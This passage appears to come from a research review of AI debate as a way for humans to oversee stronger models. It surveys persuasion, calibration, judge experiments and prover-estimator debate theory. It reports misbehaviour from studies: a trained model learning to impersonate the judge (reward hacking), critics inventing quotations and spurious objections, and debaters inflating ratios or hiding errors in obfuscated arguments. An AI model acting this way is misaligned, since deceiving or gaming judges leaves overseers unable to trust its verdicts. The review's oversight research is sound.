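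Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The researchers used an AI model to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Across eight persuasion strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

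Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100 in an automated fact-check. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to supply information, compared with 78% under other strategies. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made about 22 claims, of which 30% (roughly six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had about 6 claims, of which 16% (roughly one) were inaccurate.

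The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model trying to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. A debater trained to win could therefore become less accurate even if false claims were no more persuasive than true ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people, including world debating champions. The AI was more persuasive than every group. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, but they also made its replies shorter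 and slower, so the number of claims may not explain all of the AI's advantage.

Across the groups in that study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a debate judge gives a verdict straight away, before the effect can fade.

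Neither study separated statistics from other facts, so the results can't show whether numbers persuade better than facts without numbers. A claim that a policy cut costs by 12% and a claim that another country had adopted it would both count as facts. An AI debater's likelihood ratio might not count as a fact if it is only the debater's opinion, since a fact-checker would have nothing to check it against. The issues were also matters of political opinion, so a shift in either direction was neither correct nor mistaken.

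*Tailored Truths* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of statistics, and its results give little reason to think that statistics persuade on their own. An AI that argued with people using made-up statistics was about as persuasive as a written argument, and so was an AI that used a simple style of debate. Only a mixed strategy was consistently more persuasive than written arguments. Made-up numbers might still help a debater who combines them with other tactics.

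AI debaters will probably give judges many statistics even if no one asks for them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found more statistical arguments in essays by people who relied heavily on AI than in essays by people who wrote their own. Researchers testing the effect of numerical arguments would therefore need to tell some debaters to avoid numbers, and check that they did.

### When only one side has numbers

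The strongest evidence that people give more weight to information in numbers comes from experiments that did not involve an AI. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 people. Participants chose between options that each had an advantage, such as two employees with different strengths. The researchers varied which quality they described in numbers. Participants were more likely to choose an option when the quality it was better on was the one described in numbers.

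Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* applies this to treatment for terminal cancer. A doctor can easily put a number on how much longer a patient might live, but not on the quality of that life, so the patient may give too much weight to survival. The researchers attribute this to numbers being easier to compare than words or pictures. An article quoted in *Numbers in Decision-making* adds that the preference for numbers weakened only when they were harder to process.

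This is consistent with the finding that jurors give a large likelihood ratio too little weight. A judge could treat a ratio of 1,000 as if it were 10 and still give it more weight than an equally strong argument in words. In the outage example, one debater might say that errors in this component are four times more likely after an update, while the other says the temperature records point strongly to a hardware fault. The judge can't easily compare "four times" with "strongly". If the judge responds like Chang and colleagues' participants, the first debater gains an advantage just by using a number.

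That is an inference, because those participants were choosing what they preferred, not deciding what was true. They also had no reason to suspect that the numbers were invented. If the effect does carry over to debate, it will favour whichever side can put numbers on its case, which may just be the side whose evidence is easier to count. An opponent could respond by adding numbers too, even without a good basis for them. A long chain might lose the advantage if it was too hard to follow.

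### How well calibrated are the numbers?

Trusting an AI's probabilities makes sense only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that claims it rates at 80% are true about 80% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal confidence predicted accuracy fairly well, though it was too high on the exam questions and somewhat too low on the trivia. But the number a model gives when asked may not match its internal confidence.

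*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, but 80% of the time on a numerical scale, where it tended to choose 5 ("certain") whatever the situation. One model's use of a short scale may not predict how others use percentages, but the result is a reason not to assume that a number reflects more careful thought than a phrase does. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model may also report high confidence because it is committed to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

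Training can make a model's numbers express its uncertainty more faithfully. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained versions of OLMo 2, an open model, to express uncertainty in words or in numbers. On three sets of questions, the numerical version scored 0.78 to 0.81 for faithfulness, slightly better than the 0.76 to 0.78 of a version that used words. A faithful number can still be wrong if the model is confident in a wrong answer.

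These results concern models that give their own answers, and it is unclear how well calibrated they would stay if someone assigned them a side. Two findings give indirect reason for doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, concludes that the conversation around a question heavily biases both the confidence models state and its calibration. Hackenburg and colleagues' models also became less accurate when instructed to persuade with information, although the researchers measured the accuracy of the models' factual claims, not their probabilities.

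If a consultant always gives its assigned answer an 85% probability, and half of those answers are wrong, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points on average, no matter how much it knows about the subject.

An experimenter could test whether a model overstates the probability of its assigned answer, even without knowing which answer is right. The same model would argue each side of a question in separate conversations and state the probability of its assigned answer. If it gives 85% for one answer and 80% for the other, the total is 165%, so at least one figure must be too high. A total of 100% would not prove that the model was calibrated, because 85% and 15% could both be wrong. Asking the model for an estimate before assigning it a side would show how far each assignment moved the probability.

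### Separating evidence from ignorance

A debater who honestly gives a probability of 50% might have strong evidence on both sides or almost no evidence at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes distinguishing between these cases. The brief is about experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the idea applies to any probability based on little data.

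Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility*, meaning whatever the evidence does not rule out, is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3, but that single figure does not show how much is unknown.

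An expert would divide 100% between evidence for a claim, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is the first and third together. Lohn calculates an ordinary probability by ignoring the third part:

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

In the outage example, a debater who says the update was 87% likely to be the cause might have 87% evidence for, 13% against and no ignorance, or 8.7% for, 1.3% against and 90% ignorance. The probability is the same, but in the second case Belief is under 9% and Plausibility is nearly 99%. A judge who saw those figures would know that the 87% was based on very little evidence.

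The difference matters even more when someone combines several estimates. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. If they are evidence against it, the experts partly conflict. Two common ways to handle the conflict are Dempster's rule, which discards it and rescales the rest, and Yager's rule, which counts it as ignorance.

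| Meaning of the remainder | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, by Dempster's rule | 4% | 4% |
| Evidence against, by Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

The same two numbers can therefore make a catastrophe look more likely or less likely than either expert thought. Lohn acknowledges that it can be unclear which rule to use, that some combinations give paradoxical results, and that people may be no better at estimating Belief than probability. The brief does not test whether readers understand these figures better. Its simplest suggestion, which avoids the mathematics, is to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the claim, as well as how probable the claim is.

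A debate judge could ask the same two questions about each ratio in a chain. An honest debater could then admit that a ratio of 5 was mostly a guess without having to change it to 1. But a dishonest debater could understate their ignorance as easily as inflate the ratio.

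## What do experiments show about human judges of AI debates?

In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. Michael and colleagues showed this in 2023 with human debaters, and Akbir Khan and others showed it in 2024 with AI debaters. In the 2024 study, human judges answered up to 88% of difficult reading questions correctly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reported smaller and less consistent gains when AI judges could already see the whole problem.

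In newer experiments, people usually judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser, but a debater's style can move verdicts by several percentage points. None of these experiments tests numerical argument by itself.

### Two debaters compared with one adviser

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments on claims about little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it among people who read a debate and judged it alone. Chance would produce a change that large about 3% of the time, after allowing for the number of tests the researchers ran. Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

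The debate group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would also have risen if people had just guessed again after reading. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that size, a nine-point gap in final accuracy would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Other participants read a debate before discussing it in small groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That gain was not statistically significant by itself, but it was in the same direction as the debate group's.

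The discussion then did not improve accuracy, which ended at 62.2%. Combining separate verdicts by vote worked better. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the individual verdicts as group votes, a simple majority raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighted voting, in which more confident judges count for more, raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human panels. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 72 groups, which would mean the two voting methods ended only two groups apart.

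Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are right more often, as they were here. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the judgments Carro and colleagues pooled for this comparison, and 75% among those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already.

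Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already held strong opinions. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The AI advisers had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask them questions. There were 448 sessions in each format.

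| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large in the mainstream group mainly because consultancy made their judgments worse. Among sceptics, the final gap of 4.7 points between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. Consultancy did the most harm when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of those 140 sessions.

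Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge with the 70% accuracy seen after debate could score 0.21 by saying "70%" every time, and one with the 60% accuracy seen after consultancy could score 0.24 by always saying "60%". Even after debate, then, judges' confidence ratings were slightly less useful than one fixed number, which makes them a poor basis for the prior odds that an evidential chain needs from a judge.

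### The same tactics for the true side and the false side

When debate raises accuracy, judges may be responding to better evidence or to better rhetoric from the side that happens to be right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues separated these explanations in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) by giving the same rhetorical tactics to the truthful side in some debates and to the untruthful side in others.

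The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. One AI debater correctly accused Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels would leave marks in the bedroom carpet. The other accused Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. In every story, the wrongly accused suspect was the innocent one with the most net guilty votes (guilty minus innocent) from readers on a puzzle website.

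In each six-turn debate, both sides described the events, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other. The debaters could interpret facts from the story but were told not to invent any. For each of the four stories, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 altered versions, two for each combination of the four tactics and two sides, which made 68 debates in total.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a check or read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate without seeing the original story, and earned a small bonus if they picked the side that accused the real culprit.

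| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift toward that debater, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Treated one early fact as the standard for judging all later evidence | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added another reason, with more facts and explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
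| All four combined | – | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Across all the tactics, judges chose the side using the tactic in 174 of 297 altered debates, or 58.6%. Each tactic appeared about equally often on the two sides, so judges unaffected by it would have chosen that side about half the time. The tactics increased votes for false accusations as well as true ones, so winning a debate became a weaker sign of being right.

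Comparing debates by which side used a tactic gives the same figure. When the side that spoke first used one, 66.9% of judges chose that side. When its opponent used one, 49.7% still chose the first side. Half of this 17.2-point gap is 8.6 points. The plain debates don't fit this pattern as well, because 70.8% of their judges chose the first side, slightly more than when that side used a tactic. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates, but the evidence for the shift comes from swapping the tactic between sides, not from adding it to a plain debate.

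### How far the result applies to real debates

Liu and colleagues rewrote only the turns of the side using the tactic and left the opponent's turns unchanged. The opponent could therefore dispute the accusation, but could not point out a false dilemma or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to work because opponents expose such tactics. The 8.6 points measure how much a tactic gains when nobody objects to it, and a good reply might reduce that gain.

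Besides adding words, the verbosity tactic gave the judge a second piece of evidence from the story. A judge who had never read the story had some reason to consider that evidence, so part of the tactic's effect, the largest in the table, may come from sensible reasoning.

The researchers also screened the altered debates by having six AI models judge each one and its plain version. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved toward the side using the tactic and none moved away from it, and otherwise generated it again. The altered debates shown to human judges had therefore already swayed at least one AI judge, which probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary jargon or wordiness. But reinforcement learning also keeps whatever wording wins, so the results may be a better guide to trained debaters than to untrained ones.

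The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points comes from resampling the judges' verdicts. The experiment used only four stories, and the interval doesn't measure how much the result might change with different ones.

### Why the result for jargon is inconclusive

Jargon is the tactic most like a probability chain, because both can make ordinary evidence sound more rigorous than it is. In Liu and colleagues' example, a debater says that a witness's mistake about time "has limited probative value" instead of "doesn't matter much." The tactic added no numbers, though, and a number might persuade more than jargon because it seems to come from measurement, or less because it gives the opponent something definite to attack.

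The shift of 7.2 points for jargon was not statistically significant, and neither was any other tactic's. This is weak evidence that jargon has no effect, because the experiment was too small to test the tactics separately. Suppose a debater wins 60% of verdicts without a tactic and 68.6% with it. An experiment that compares the two would need this many judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

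n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.686 × 0.314) / 0.086² ≈ 483

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The brackets with percentages measure how much verdicts vary between judges. A slightly more exact formula gives 486, so the experiment needs about 490 judges per group.

Swapping the tactic between sides requires fewer judges, about 120 per placement, because the two placements differ by about 17 points instead of 8.6. Liu and colleagues had 36 to 40 judges for each tactic, so a real effect of that size would reach statistical significance only about one time in three. The four estimates also did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment can't show whether jargon works better or worse than the other tactics.

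### What judges noticed and what they relied on

Few judges recognised the tactics. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate said they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the side using the tactic, and 11% correctly named the tactic. Jargon was especially hard to notice. Judges reported bias in 49% of the debates that used jargon, about the same rate as in the plain debates.

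Judges who correctly named the side that used a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. They may have discounted its arguments because they noticed the tactic. But they were questioned after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Either way, these judges were no better at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). This makes sense, since the truthful side used a tactic as often as the other side did. Similarly, a judge who learned to distrust every debater who presents a calculation would reject sound calculations along with bad ones.

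Judges who said they knew the tactic well were no less likely to follow it. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges in Carro and colleagues' study. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore do harm on questions like these.

Liu and colleagues analysed 242 written explanations. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), and the others 46% of the time (86 of 186). This advantage came mostly from one story, so it doesn't show that judges should always look for physical evidence. In the necklace case, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on it did slightly worse than the others (63% compared with 76%). Judges in the other two stories hardly mentioned it.

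The necklace case suggests one way likelihood ratios might help. Many judges who got it wrong focused on the colonel's large pockets. But he would own that suit whether or not he was a thief, so the pockets should have a ratio not far above 1. Heel marks beside the bed are much more probable if Fiona went into the bedroom than if she did not. Requiring debaters to state both probabilities would make this difference easier to see, although an untruthful debater could still assign the pockets a ratio of 5.

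### Does it matter who speaks first?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, which they describe as balanced because the truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story, so the gap could also be explained by the stories in which the truthful side spoke first being easier to judge.

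Votes from the puzzle website give a rough measure of how easy each story is. In the table below, net votes are the number of readers who thought the real culprit was guilty minus the number who thought them innocent. The accuracy figures cover the judges who explained their verdicts.

| Story | Side that spoke first | Readers' net votes against the culprit | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
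| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Truthful | 1,149 | 72% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Untruthful | 1,005 | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Untruthful | 395 | 29% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Truthful | 298 | 66% |

Readers found the quarterback and trophy stories about equally easy, and the other two about equally hard. In both pairs, judges did much better when the truthful side spoke first. This makes it more plausible that speaking order affected the judges, but four stories are too few to establish it, and a story that is easy to read may be hard to judge from a debate. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because earlier work by Carro and others found that judges favoured the *second* speaker. For that reason, the debaters in their 2026 experiment wrote each round at the same time.

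Speaking order could matter a great deal when debaters use numbers. If one debater states a ratio of 20 and the other replies that it should be 2, the judge may start from 20 and adjust too little. An experiment on numerical argument would have to run each question in both speaking orders. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an advantage of speaking first for an advantage of using numbers.

### What can a judge check in a probability chain?

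How useful an opponent's objection is depends partly on what the judge does with it. Elasky and colleagues studied this with AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

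The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. One of the gains fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so the size of that gain depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

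Debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge was after seeing the answer alone. The judge also had to check the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in 91% to 100% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and from 67% to 53%. Neither condition held in the unsuccessful pairs, so the five pairs can't show how much each condition matters.

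Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which checking the critic's argument helped the judge reach the right verdict. A program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, so that the number of points in each branch, summed over all branches, equaled a requested total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, n. The critic replied that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the branch starting at the root contains all n points and each of the other n − 1 branches contains at least one. With three points the minimum is 5, but the program accepted 3. The judge worked through this example and changed its verdict on the program from correct to incorrect.

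In one unsuccessful case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge produced a neat table of checks, but the row for zero described a special case that the program did not contain. The judge then rejected the objection with high confidence.

These findings come from AI judges, and applying them to probability chains is an inference. The multiplication is the easiest part of a chain to check, but the mistake is rarely there. In the outage example, 5 × 4 × 3 does equal 60, but the numbers should not have been multiplied because traffic surges could explain all three pieces of evidence. A judge who recalculated the product might believe they had verified the argument, much as the AI judge's table looked like verification.

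A useful critic would have to reduce the dispute to a smaller question that the judge can examine. If the company keeps records of past outages, the critic could ask the judge to look at those that began soon after an update but had another cause, and count how many had the changed component in their logs. Without such records, if one debater says the ratio is 4 and the other says 1.5, a weak judge can only decide whom to believe. Debate failed to help Elasky and colleagues' judges in that situation.

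Conjunctive chains, in which every step must hold, are easier to attack in this way because disproving one step is enough. But if the debaters disagree only about whether a step's probability is 90% or 70%, the judge again has to compare their opinions.

The other condition, that a critic must be better than the judge at telling whether a ratio is reasonable, may be harder to meet. A model that can find bugs in a program won't necessarily know how often an error appears in server logs.

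### What happens when debaters train against the judge

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and had no chance to learn from the verdicts. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used verdicts to train a model. They were mainly concerned about *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn higher rewards without doing the task better.

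Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its rewards kept rising. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

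The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It found some real gaps in the solutions, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues write that the critic used capital letters and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. They accept some of this behaviour because only the solver's first answer matters once training ends, and the critic's job is to attack that answer as hard as possible. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

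Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. By the end of training, they behaved just like critics told to attack, because the reward depended on winning. An instruction to state honest likelihood ratios would probably stop working in the same way unless the reward also depended on honesty. The limit of 50 to 150 words that kept critics from dominating would do little to prevent inflated ratios, because a ratio of 50 takes no more words to state than a ratio of 5.

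Kenton and colleagues also tried training without a critic but with solutions set out in numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with the ordinary format and then declined quickly. They suspect that the formatting distracted the model from the mathematics. A layout that looks easy to check didn't prevent the decline by itself, though it may still help when an opponent can attack the steps.

### The missing experiment

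No published experiment seems to have varied only whether AI debaters use numbers. The closest is Liu and colleagues' jargon condition, which contains no numbers.

Liu and colleagues' design could provide that test with some changes. Likelihood ratios would replace the tactics, and in some debates both sides could use them. Every version would need the same evidence, with the strength of each item given in words where the rules did not allow numbers. The opponent would need to read the numbers before replying, so that the experiment tests a debate rather than just a one-sided calculation. The researchers would also need many more than four questions, each shown in both speaking orders. They could run screened and unscreened debates separately to compare numbers in ordinary use with numbers selected because they work.

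One important experiment would compare debates in which both sides use numbers with debates in which neither does. If judges were 60% accurate without numbers, detecting a rise to 68.6% would take about 490 judges per group, or 980 in total. That is more than Liu and colleagues and Carro and colleagues had combined. Detecting a rise of only five percentage points would take about 1,470 judges per group.

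## Can debate rules use probabilities without making the judge weigh the whole chain?

Experiments like those would show how judges respond when debaters offer numbers freely. The rules could instead require debaters to use probabilities to narrow the dispute, leaving the judge to decide only one small point. Theorists have proved that this can work for some kinds of argument if the debaters are well matched and the judge answers small questions reliably. The proofs mostly don't cover long chains in which every step must be true, and no published experiment seems to have tried these rules with human judges.

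### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In the recursive form of debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the opponent picks the one it thinks is false. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something the judge can check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem with this after tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. This is an *obfuscated argument*, one split into so many steps that neither debater can find the false one. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for it.

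Suppose a debater defends a false claim with 100 plausible steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. The opponent may know from other evidence that the claim is false, but not which step is wrong. If it attacks a step at random, 99 times out of 100 the judge will find nothing wrong and the false claim will win. If the debater splits each step into 100 smaller ones, the chance of picking the mistake falls to 1 in 10,000.

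Putting a probability on each step does not solve this. One of the 100 steps is certainly wrong, but the debaters don't know which, so the debater can truthfully say that each step is 99% likely to be right. Multiplying these probabilities gives 37%, but that assumes the steps are independent. Here the claim has no chance of being true, because one step is always wrong. If all 100 steps instead relied on a single assumption with a 1% chance of being false, the claim would be 99% likely. The same 100 figures are therefore compatible with any answer from 0% to 99%.

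*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) repeats a mathematical example from Barnes. Fast tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains one. Both debaters know that this is false for at least one range. To show which one, the opponent would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

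### Turning the probabilities into bets

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this problem. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, without having to find the mistake.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for how their truth determines the truth of the claim.
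3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, taking into account how the subclaims depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. The players repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

The prover first receives a small reward in proportion to the probability that the estimator gave its answer. After that, each round pays:

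prover's reward = weight × direction × (result − estimator's earlier probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In most rounds, the result is the probability that the estimator's new figures imply for the claim, so the prover gains by spotting an inconsistency. In the last round, the result is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. Later rounds have larger weights, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

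In an invented example, the prover claims that a software update caused an outage. Its evidence is that removing the update stopped the errors in each of four regions. Everyone agrees that the claim is true if at least three of the four regional results hold up. There is one round of splitting, and the weights are 1/4 for the first reward, 1/2 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's decision.

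| Situation | Estimator's figure for the claim | Figure for each region | First reward | Consistency check | Judge's decision | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, both players honest | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Claim true, estimator lies about the claim only | 40% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Claim true, estimator lies throughout | 40% | 70% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
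| Claim false, neither player knows which two regions are wrong | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 on average |

In the second row, the estimator's probabilities contradict each other, and the prover earns half of the 60-point gap. In the third row, the estimator avoids a contradiction by assigning a 60% chance to two of the four results being wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each result then has a 30% chance of being wrong. The prover picks any region, says "too low", and earns 0.30 when the judge confirms the result.

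The last row shows an obfuscated argument. The estimator knows that two results are wrong but not which, so it gives each 50%. The prover doesn't know either, so its guess about the direction is no better than chance. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake to stop the prover from profiting. In all four cases, the judge rules on one regional result and never has to combine probabilities.

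### What the theorems promise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first, *completeness*, is that an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful. This requires that the prover know the answer to every subclaim and that its argument meet a stability condition, explained below. The second, *soundness*, is about dishonest provers. Whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward close to what it earns from correct answers. That estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, even if the arguments are obfuscated or unstable.

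Both results imply that honesty should earn the highest reward in training, but not that the judge will reach the right verdict in each debate. The soundness result also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover might still earn more reward by lying on some of them.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for questions that need debate. Training would have to produce a similar strategy from the rewards alone. The computation allowed for the estimator also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

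The two players must also know roughly the same things. If the prover knew which regional results were wrong and the estimator didn't, the prover could pick one of those, answer "too high" and win 0.50. Asked about this, Irving said that the method needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows. Using two copies of the same model is one way to approximate that.

### Why some correct arguments fail

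Suppose the prover has a true claim with 100 necessary steps, all correct. A dishonest estimator can say that the claim is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, but that it doesn't know which, and so give each step a 99% chance of being right. These figures are consistent, so the prover gets nothing until the judge confirms a step, and then only 0.01. With the weights above, the honest prover ends with 0.01 instead of 0.25. A prover with a false 100-step argument would average 0, so the rewards for true and false claims are almost the same.

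The stability condition excludes arguments like this. An argument is stable if a small error in each subclaim's probability can change the claim's probability by at most ρ (rho) times that error. In the four-region example ρ is 2, because an error of 30 points in each region can move the claim by at most 60. For 100 necessary steps ρ is 100, because an error of one point in each can move the claim from 100% to 0%. Different weights could accommodate a ρ of 100, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward would shrink from 1/4 to 1/10,000, and trainers would need far more debates to detect it.

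A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The 2025 version used *conditional* probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given how the earlier ones turned out. The revised version uses *marginal* probabilities, the overall probability of each subclaim when the others are unknown. In the 100-step example, the dishonest estimator's marginal probabilities are all within one percentage point of the truth. But its account implies that if the first 99 steps are right, the last must be wrong, so that conditional probability is off by 100 percentage points. A definition based on conditional probabilities would therefore treat this estimator as very inaccurate, even though the prover could find little to dispute in any single step's marginal probability.

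The new condition is stricter, so an argument could pass the old test and fail the new one. In the four-region example, if every conditional probability must be within 10 points of the truth, the estimator can put the chance that the claim is false at no more than about 5%. If only the marginal probabilities must be that close, the estimator can raise that figure to 20% by treating the results as failing in pairs.

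Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a prover can make an argument stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so if stability comes from this method, safety depends on establishing independence some other way. The method would fail in the earlier outage example, because one hidden cause, the traffic surge, accounted for all three pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

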